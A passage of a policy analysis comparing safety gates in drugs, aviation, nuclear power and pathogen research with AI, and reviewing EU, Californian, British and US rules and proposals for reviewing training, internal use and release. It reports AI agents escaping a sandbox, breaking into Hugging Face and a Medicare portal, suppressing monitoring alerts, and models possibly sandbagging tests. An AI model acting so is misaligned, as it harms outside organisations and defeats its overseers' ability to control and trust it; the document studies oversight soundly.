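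Staged trials protect people only if somebody reviews the results between stages. In London in 2006, researchers gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six volunteers in quick succession. All six soon suffered organ failure, though they survived. The regulator had approved the trial, and tests on monkeys had not shown the danger. Under European guidance, researchers should now treat one person first and wait before treating the next.

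Aircraft makers face a similar problem because they have to fly a new design to show that it is safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore issues an experimental certificate for test flights, separate from the type certificate that approves the finished design. The maker tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, how many it expects to make and where. The maker may not carry paying passengers and has to test over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic. Before the official certification flights, it must complete the necessary ground tests, report on its own test flights and show that the crew could escape in an emergency.

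The tests often lead to changes, and those need review too. While testing the 737 MAX in 2016, Boeing extended an automatic system called MCAS to low speeds and let it push the aircraft's nose down more strongly. According to the US Justice Department, Boeing did not disclose the extension to the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn. MCAS later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

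### Research on dangerous pathogens

A drug or an aircraft endangers the public mostly once people use it widely, but some experiments on pathogens create the hazard in the laboratory, even if no one ever uses the result. In 2011, after two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a US government advisory board asked scientific journals to leave out the details. The viruses already existed by then, so the board could influence only who learned how to make them.

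In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework that moved review earlier, to before funding. A panel reviews proposed work that could reasonably be expected to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, considering the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to contain the result. The framework's two obvious weaknesses are that it doesn't cover privately funded work and that it relies on somebody predicting what the experiment will produce. A broader US policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order issued the day before required officials to revise or replace it.

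Separate US rules cover listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, whoever pays for the research. A laboratory must register before it may possess them, and it needs further, specific approval for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to the drugs doctors would use against it.

### When the emergency plan must be ready

| Activity | What must happen first | When the emergency plan is due | When people exercise it |
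|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor, two-step licence | Construction permit, then operating licence | Outline with the first application, full plan with the second | Within two years before full power, then every two years |
| British reactor | Regulator's consent at the stages it specifies | Part of the site licence conditions | As the regulator specifies; at least every three years for off-site plans |
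| Chemical plant, Seveso III | Safety report to the authorities | Company's plan before operation; authorities' plan within two years of receiving the information | At least every three years |
| British oil platform | Accepted safety case | Before operation | As often as appropriate |
| US drug trial | 30 days without an FDA objection | No separate plan; the trial plan covers monitoring | No exercise |
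| US test flights | Experimental certificate | Crew escape arrangements before official tests | No fixed exercise |
| US work on select agents | Registration, plus approval for some experiments | Required of every registered laboratory | Every year |

The nuclear rules go furthest in separating a written plan from the ability to carry it out. Before a plant gets its first full-power licence, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* requires a finding that protective measures "can and will be taken". The company must send its detailed procedures at least 180 days before the licence is due. It must also be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing one, and may not use that time to try to fix the fault and avoid a declaration. It must then be able to notify state and local governments within another 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI took weeks to report the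 Medicare breach.

Exercises must also be realistic. Companies send the NRC their scenarios in advance, but participants must not be able to guess what is coming. If an exercise fails to show that the plan works, the NRC can require another.

In 1987, the NRC considered how close to a plant's opening an exercise should be. An early exercise can be out of date by the time the plant opens, but a late one is hard to schedule because companies can't say exactly when they will be ready. Six plants had needed exemptions in two years. The NRC decided to allow up to two years between the exercise and opening for exercises that involved state and local governments, which deal with emergencies anyway. It kept the limit at one year for the plant's own staff, because companies hire many new operators in the last 12 to 18 months before opening.

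Half of the 18 public comments opposed the change. The Nuclear Information and Research Service, a campaign group, argued that equipment and procedures change most in a plant's final months, when an exercise would be most useful. The NRC replied that companies would update their plans to reflect such changes. That may be enough for a reactor, but the objection is much stronger for an AI developer, where the model, the tools and the staff can all change within a few months. A major change would be a better trigger for an exercise than a calendar date.

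### Whether the comparisons hold for AI

Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before building it, whereas an AI developer partly discovers a model's abilities by training it. A combined licence would suit a model badly because nobody could write the full list of tests and pass marks in advance. But people design the computer cluster, network, sandboxes and monitoring that a training run needs, as they did the shared package server at OpenAI. A reviewer can examine these parts before the run, much as the NRC examines a plant on paper.

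British commissioning is a better guide for the model itself. The operator runs the plant a little harder, looks at the results and asks for consent to continue. A regulator could put similar hold points at checkpoints during training. But a model's abilities may improve gradually between two checkpoints, whereas the British steps are obvious physical events. The spacing of hold points would have to depend on how capable the model already is and how fast it is improving.

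AI models might behave differently when they are being tested or find ways around their restrictions, a problem none of these industries has had with its products. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about a model than a similar result would be about a reactor, so reviewers of AI need stronger evidence about containment and monitoring.

Developers can widen exposure gradually, as drug trials do, but they should measure it differently. Drug trials count the people who take the drug, all of whom have agreed to it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the main model in that attack had no customers. For an AI agent, exposure depends more on how many copies are running and what they can reach. A first phase might allow a few agents inside a sealed network, and a later one might give them access to internal code or the open internet. Results also carry over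 from one phase to the next less well than in medicine, because a developer may retrain a model between phases, while a drug stays the same molecule.

The FDA lets a first drug trial in humans begin 30 days after it receives the application, unless it objects. This default is attractive for AI because it gives a developer a firm date and stops a regulator from delaying a project by doing nothing. It works for a first trial partly because the trial can harm only a few dozen people. The same default would be risky for a training run whose failures could affect other companies, unless the reviewer had enough staff to read every application in time.

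A practical objection to any kind of licensing is that software changes often, and no regulator could approve every weekly update. Aviation and nuclear regulators already treat minor and major changes differently. The FAA has a simpler process for minor changes to an approved design, and American nuclear operators can make some changes without the NRC's prior approval. An AI regulator could let developers log routine fixes and require a new review when they retrain a model, give it new tools, widen its access or weaken its monitoring. But small changes can add up to a large one, as they did on the Nimrod, so somebody also has to re-examine the whole system from time to time. The five-year interval used for chemical plants is far too long for AI.

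Pathogen research is the closest parallel to training an AI model. In both, the work itself can create the hazard, containment has to be ready beforehand, and a review at publication or release comes too late. But a laboratory usually knows which organism it is starting with and which change it wants to make, while a developer can be surprised by what a general-purpose model learns. A single approval before training would therefore not be enough without hold points later in the run.

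Internal deployment most resembles a test flight. The system works, but its maker doesn't yet know it well enough to offer it to the public. Trained people use it for a stated purpose, within stated limits, and away from anyone who hasn't agreed to the risk. That last condition is the hardest to meet with an AI agent, because the internet has no equivalent of the open water over which a test aircraft can fly away from bystanders.

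Releasing a model is most like approving a drug for sale. Many people will use the drug in ways the trials did not cover, so the regulator continues to collect reports of harm and can restrict or withdraw it. The same approach works for models that customers reach through the developer's servers. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so safety depends much more on the review before release.

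## What the law requires at each stage

As of December 2026, the European Union and California require developers of frontier models to write down how they manage risk, show some of this to officials, and report certain incidents. Neither requires developers to get outside approval before they train a model, use it internally or release it. Britain has no law specifically about frontier AI. The European Commission can act against a model once it is on the market, but until then the decision to stop belongs almost entirely to the developer.

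### Which models the laws cover

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how to meet these duties, and its Safety and Security chapter contains most of what matters for review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission supervises signatories and non-signatories through its AI Office and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

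California's threshold is ten times as high. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and RL. It also covers companies that have started such a training run but not finished it. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

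New York has passed the RAISE Act and Illinois has passed SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws of all three states cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers have had to register since November.

The federal government has secured only voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company would not have to stop anything if an auditor objected.

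### Before training

Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they should usually know before a large run begins that the model will meet the threshold. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. But the Commission can't use the notification to refuse or delay the run.

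Companies that signed the Code must also have a safety framework ready within four weeks of the notification, and give the AI Office a copy. The framework describes how the company will test the model, how much risk it will accept, and when it will test again.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. That last item is the closest the law comes to requiring an incident-response plan, and the company only has to publish its general approach. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

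None of these documents serves the same purpose as the preliminary safety report for an American reactor. An official who read them all would know roughly how a company handles risk, but might not learn, for example, that next month's training run depends on one shared server.

### During training

The Code calls for lighter tests at points the developer chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing or when the model gets new tools. A company that has signed the Code may continue developing the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This creates a hold point during training, but the developer decides whether the model has passed.

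California does something similar by requiring large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to pausing training at a certain threshold and then doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian and the European rules, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce them enough. The same passage allows development to continue when the risks are acceptable, but it includes no commitment to stop training when they are not.

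SB 53 also lets a company change its framework when a promise in it becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that could have to pay it.

### Internal deployment

California requires more at this stage than the EU does. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that the model will get around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. They are confidential, and the Office has no power under SB 53 to make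 the company stop using the model.

Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace. The 66 days from the first warning on 8 May to the end of the attack on Hugging Face on 13 July could fit between two summaries. The law also doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether the term covers agents running in an evaluation.

The EU position is more contested. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product goes on the market, so it may not cover an incident in a test environment. The text mostly supports him. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory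 preamble, says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes.

That exemption applies only if the internal process is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to run or monitor its public chatbot might not qualify. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats essential internal use of this kind as placing the model on the market.

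The Act's exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Testing an agent on the live web, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, may be closer to a real-world test than to a laboratory one. This probably helps a regulator less than it seems to, because the Act's detailed rules for real-world testing concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and don't require anyone to review a safety case for a frontier model.

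The claim is weakest for a model that the company sells or intends to sell. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess the risks from its development as well as from its sale and use. The Code applies that duty throughout the model's life. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the Act's duties for models probably would not have applied to it. OpenAI does sell the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has to assess that model's systemic risks.

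So Huijts is right about prototypes, but the claim is too broad for models on their way to market. OpenAI also appears to read its duties narrowly. Its framework applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases" where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

### Release

A company that signed the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report sets out the risks, the test results and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, which makes it the closest thing to a safety case in current law. Independent evaluators must normally have tested the model too, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. But the Office doesn't have to approve the report. A company acting in good faith may send the full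 version up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one on time.

After a model is released, the European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can stop the use of a model that runs on the developer's servers, but they come too late to stop the use of weights that have already been published.

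California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large frontier developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted report for five years. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, outsiders may not have read it before release, and the law gives no official the power to block the release. Sharing a model with an outside evaluator doesn't count as release, so it doesn't trigger the reporting duty.

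### Who may audit

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further Californian laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they check a company's compliance with Californian AI law. Auditors may not audit their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations.

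Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029. An order Newsom signed on 18 September brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

How auditors are paid is still a problem. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both bills, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a METR employee told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Newsom's expert panel has since suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. That would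 matter a great deal if developers ever needed an auditor's approval to continue a training run.

### After an incident

| Rule | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
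| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and California's run from when the developer discovers the incident. A short deadline does little for a company that discovers breaches months after they happen, as OpenAI has, until its monitoring improves.

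The definitions matter even more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

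On this wording, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Medicare breach to California, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear. A lawyer could argue that the agents' behaviour fell under the deception category, but OpenAI would make the first judgement. The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI come closer to that category than either breach does. Even there, someone would have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

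Oddly, the law defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its whistleblower rules than in its reporting rules. Under the whistleblower rules, theft of weights counts if it causes any property damage. Those rules protect the employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, who may therefore be dealing with a critical safety incident, as the whistleblower rules define it, that their employer has no duty to report.

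OpenAI has separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. The safety plan's definitions are deliberately broader than the law's, and staff check afterwards whether a case is legally reportable. This order is sensible because staff can contain a problem before the lawyers have classified it. In its framework, the company promises to meet legal deadlines but gives no time limit of its own for warning a victim.

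General law also applies. California's suit against OpenAI could lead to a binding restriction on testing, but only after the harm has occurred and probably after years of litigation.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, examined how California should carry out SB 53. It defends the law's basic approach, which is to trust companies to design their own safety practices, require them to disclose evidence, and let public bodies check that evidence. The study argues that governments know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, and that waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed.

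In their account, much depends on choices California is still making, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials sort incident reports. They also want more capacity for independent evaluation, and they want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. That last recommendation is hard to meet through better administration alone because the definition of an incident is narrow.

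It is too early to judge the law by its results, because the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first public summary of incident reports until 2027. Some of the people involved in the study also now have a stake in the outcome, because one of its writers has moved to that Office, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The study's case for gathering evidence first is reasonable for questions such as how to write a good framework, but it is less convincing as a reason to let a developer restart a test after its agents have broken out of a sandbox.

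### Proposals for a power to stop

Two proposals published on 18 November 2026 would go further. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. They include weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model early only if the developer cooperates, and the developer doesn't have to act if AISI disagrees with it about safety.

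The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could order outside checks of a developer's safety claims, halt high-risk training runs or tests, hold back or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk the country accepts, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

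These powers would create real gates, including hold points during training, but the committee acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could keep an American model off its market, but it would struggle to pause a training run in an American data centre. The committee also wants an international convention, which would have to deal with that problem.

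The government has been more cautious. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four safeguards: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he wants countries to agree on them at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. None of these safeguards would by itself let a regulator stop a run. Industry has also made suggestions. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation.

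In California, Newsom's panel recommended independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). It also recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. According to Jefferson Public Radio, developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A compulsory test can stop a model from moving to the next stage only if the law also states what happens when the model fails, so a bill based on these recommendations would need to specify that. Legislators could introduce such a bill from 7 December.

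### Where the gates are

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. The process largely concerns content, and the rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

The table compares the EU, California and Britain. New York and Illinois take broadly the same approach as California. The White House accord is voluntary at every stage.

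| Stage | European Union | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Disclosure: notice to the Commission, framework to the AI Office | Disclosure: published framework | No legal duty |
| During training | No outside gate; under the Code, the developer decides whether to continue | No outside gate; penalties for breaking its own framework | No legal duty |
| Internal deployment | Largely outside the Act, with exceptions | Disclosure: confidential summaries, usually every three months | No legal duty; AISI access is voluntary |
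| Release | Disclosure: Model Report; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards | Disclosure: public report, at the latest on the day of release | No legal duty; AISI access is voluntary |
| After an incident | Disclosure within 2 to 15 days under the Code; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a marketed model | Disclosure within 24 hours or 15 days; no shutdown power yet | No AI-specific duty to report |

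## Whether to gate training or deployment

A legislature that gave an outside reviewer the power to refuse would have to decide whether that power covered the start of a training run, a release, or any further work on a model above a certain level of ability. Some people would give nobody this power, and others believe no reviewer could use it well enough to make advanced AI safe.

### The case for waiting until release

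A reviewer can test a trained model before its release and, if they reject it, point to a fault for the developer to fix. A reviewer who refuses to let training begin has only a forecast to rely on. If the developer disputes that forecast, nobody can settle the disagreement without training the model.

Release is also when most people first encounter the model. A gate at that point lets researchers train models and try new designs without asking for permission, which helps safety research as much as any other kind.

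Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean tolerating a lot of risk. He favoured rough "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and keeps revising the promise as it learns. His reasoning suggests saving compulsory decisions for the stage with the best evidence, though he wasn't arguing about where to put a gate.

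The frontier AI rules in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, come close to this position. They would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, though Anthropic cautioned against giving regulators overly broad power. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside testers would check for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this with aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it ships.

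The comparison with aviation also supports an earlier gate, since aircraft makers need permission for test flights too. AI agents have already broken into outside organisations during tests, so it is hard to argue that the public is safe before release.

### What a release reviewer cannot see

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases written only for deployment because testing a finished model reveals little about how its developers built it. For example, a developer might have changed the training to limit what the model can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the model refuses a tester's request for help with a weapon, the refusal alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to decline. The training records would help distinguish the two.

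Feakins and colleagues aim much of their criticism at an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on deployment decisions and mention that developers could adapt the method to decisions about continuing training. Feakins's team also disagrees with Hilton and colleagues, who imply that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins's team suggests that a safe organisation becomes more important as models become more capable and harder to understand. A reviewer can probably judge an organisation better by watching it make decisions than by reading about those decisions a year later.

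Feakins and colleagues are not quite arguing for gating training. They also criticise Hilton and colleagues for proposing a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages affect each other. They want a single safety case that covers the system's whole life, and a regulator could get partway there by requiring developers to keep their records and the release reviewer to read them. In the Hugging Face case, such a reviewer might have discovered that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing infrastructure, but the review would still have come after the attack.

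### The case for a gate before training

A model can cause harm before the company releases it, and its weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) deals with AI systems that do AI research, and recommends that developers protect critical software against theft by outsiders, their own staff and AI systems. It also recommends that they rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from such research. Neither precaution can wait for a release. A review at that point would not stop a thief from using weights copied during training.

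Stopping a project also costs least before the developer has spent the money. The Shoreham nuclear plant showed how hard it is to refuse a finished project. Anthropic provided a small example of pausing earlier when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to shift staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

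A company can delay a large training run for six weeks without abandoning a model. But Anthropic chose the date itself and will decide whether it is ready, and a company may be less cooperative when someone else decides.

Large training runs are few, because only a handful of companies can pay for them, and fairly visible, because they need data centres that are hard to conceal. A small team of officials could plausibly read the plan for every run above a high threshold, but not for every chatbot or app built on the resulting models.

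Dangerous training is not always visible. A developer can give an existing model more RL, which may need no new data centre. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued small-scale internal research and development while it held back pretraining. Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to danger. The Decoder notes that Anthropic, in its June proposal, assumes the amount needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, and so proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually switching to measures of capability.

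The bigger difficulty with gating training is that reviewers have little evidence to judge at that stage, which is also why a release gate is attractive. If reviewers mostly approve training plans because they have no firm reason to refuse them, the gate will add paperwork and perhaps some false confidence.

### Gating by capability

A third option is to stop work at any stage if a model becomes too capable for its safeguards. METR found such commitments in developers' policies, which include conditions for halting development if a worrying capability appears before the company can mitigate it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies a similar idea to a whole country. The group, which studies how AI might develop, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability.

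OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires security controls during development, protection against misuse before release, and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

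OpenAI's framework leaves a wide gap between "High" and "Critical". The agents that attacked Hugging Face only needed to escape their sandbox and get into one company, which didn't require defeating many hardened critical systems. The framework is also designed for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer could therefore follow its thresholds faithfully and still have its agents break into someone else's computers.

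Some thresholds are also hard to notice in time. OpenAI has two tests for "Critical" self-improvement. The one it calls the lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. Anyone who waited for that test would learn that research had become dangerously fast only after it had been so for months. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, but a reviewer would have to decide when an agent had reached that level. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, and OpenAI's framework suggests that testers allow for this by using a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

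In all these policies, the developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and found little independent oversight. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on the involvement of internal auditors. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry. Many promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them, so an outsider couldn't tell in advance what would count as enough.

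OpenAI's leaders now want all developers to share the same thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers limit how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exceeds human abilities, and raise the limits as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. They also propose that developers demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each successive capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

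Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. A developer can calculate this at any checkpoint without inventing a new test, which is convenient for a gate that might fall in the middle of training.

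Perplexity would be a poor measure to use alone. Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. It also misses gains from reinforcement learning, so two models could predict text equally well even if only one had been trained on hacking tasks for three months. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

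OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. A shared threshold would reduce that disadvantage if rivals also stopped there, but somebody would have to check that they had.

### Verification without a licence

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that a government should hold such a power at all. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written in spring 2026, he argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single licensing body to handle. He also argues that the AI industry and anti-AI groups would both put political pressure on such a body, and that it would concentrate too much power over a technology that ends up almost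 everywhere.

Ball also wants some oversight of the companies. He would have the federal government require transparency about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and fund CAISI and other agencies to test models for dangers to national security. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would inspect developers to check whether their safeguards work as claimed.

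His worry about power is serious. A regulator that can refuse a training run can also favour one company, or punish another for its politics. Even an honest regulator can protect the biggest firms. The Blaze's opinion column *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can.

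The problem of scope seems more manageable, because a licensing body could cover only the four dangers on Anthropic's list and the few companies that build frontier models, and leave bias, copyright and children's safety to others. That is still a hard job, but it is much closer to what existing regulators do.

Under private verification, an inspector who finds a serious fault may have no power to stop the work. Ball has since become more worried about speed. He signed an open letter calling for the frontier to be paced, and wants progress slowed temporarily to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A person can want slower progress and still distrust a licensing agency, but someone has to enforce the slowdown.

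### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and many AI safety advocates were furious. The draft showed what a compromise between private verification and a government veto might look like. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its contents.

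Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department. Developers could pay them, but not by an amount that varied with their findings, and an evaluator who discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

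These conditions would make the power very hard to use during an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for three days before they began breaking into Hugging Face. An evaluator who noticed them on the first day could have met the 72-hour deadline and still reported too late. The department would then have had to persuade a judge that more than $1 billion in damage was imminent, and the evidence available that week probably didn't show that.

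Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim judged the draft weaker because it would make a model much harder to block and set no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. His objection applies equally to Ball's network of private inspectors, unless someone decides who qualifies to join.

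The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that this wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

### Amodei's five principles

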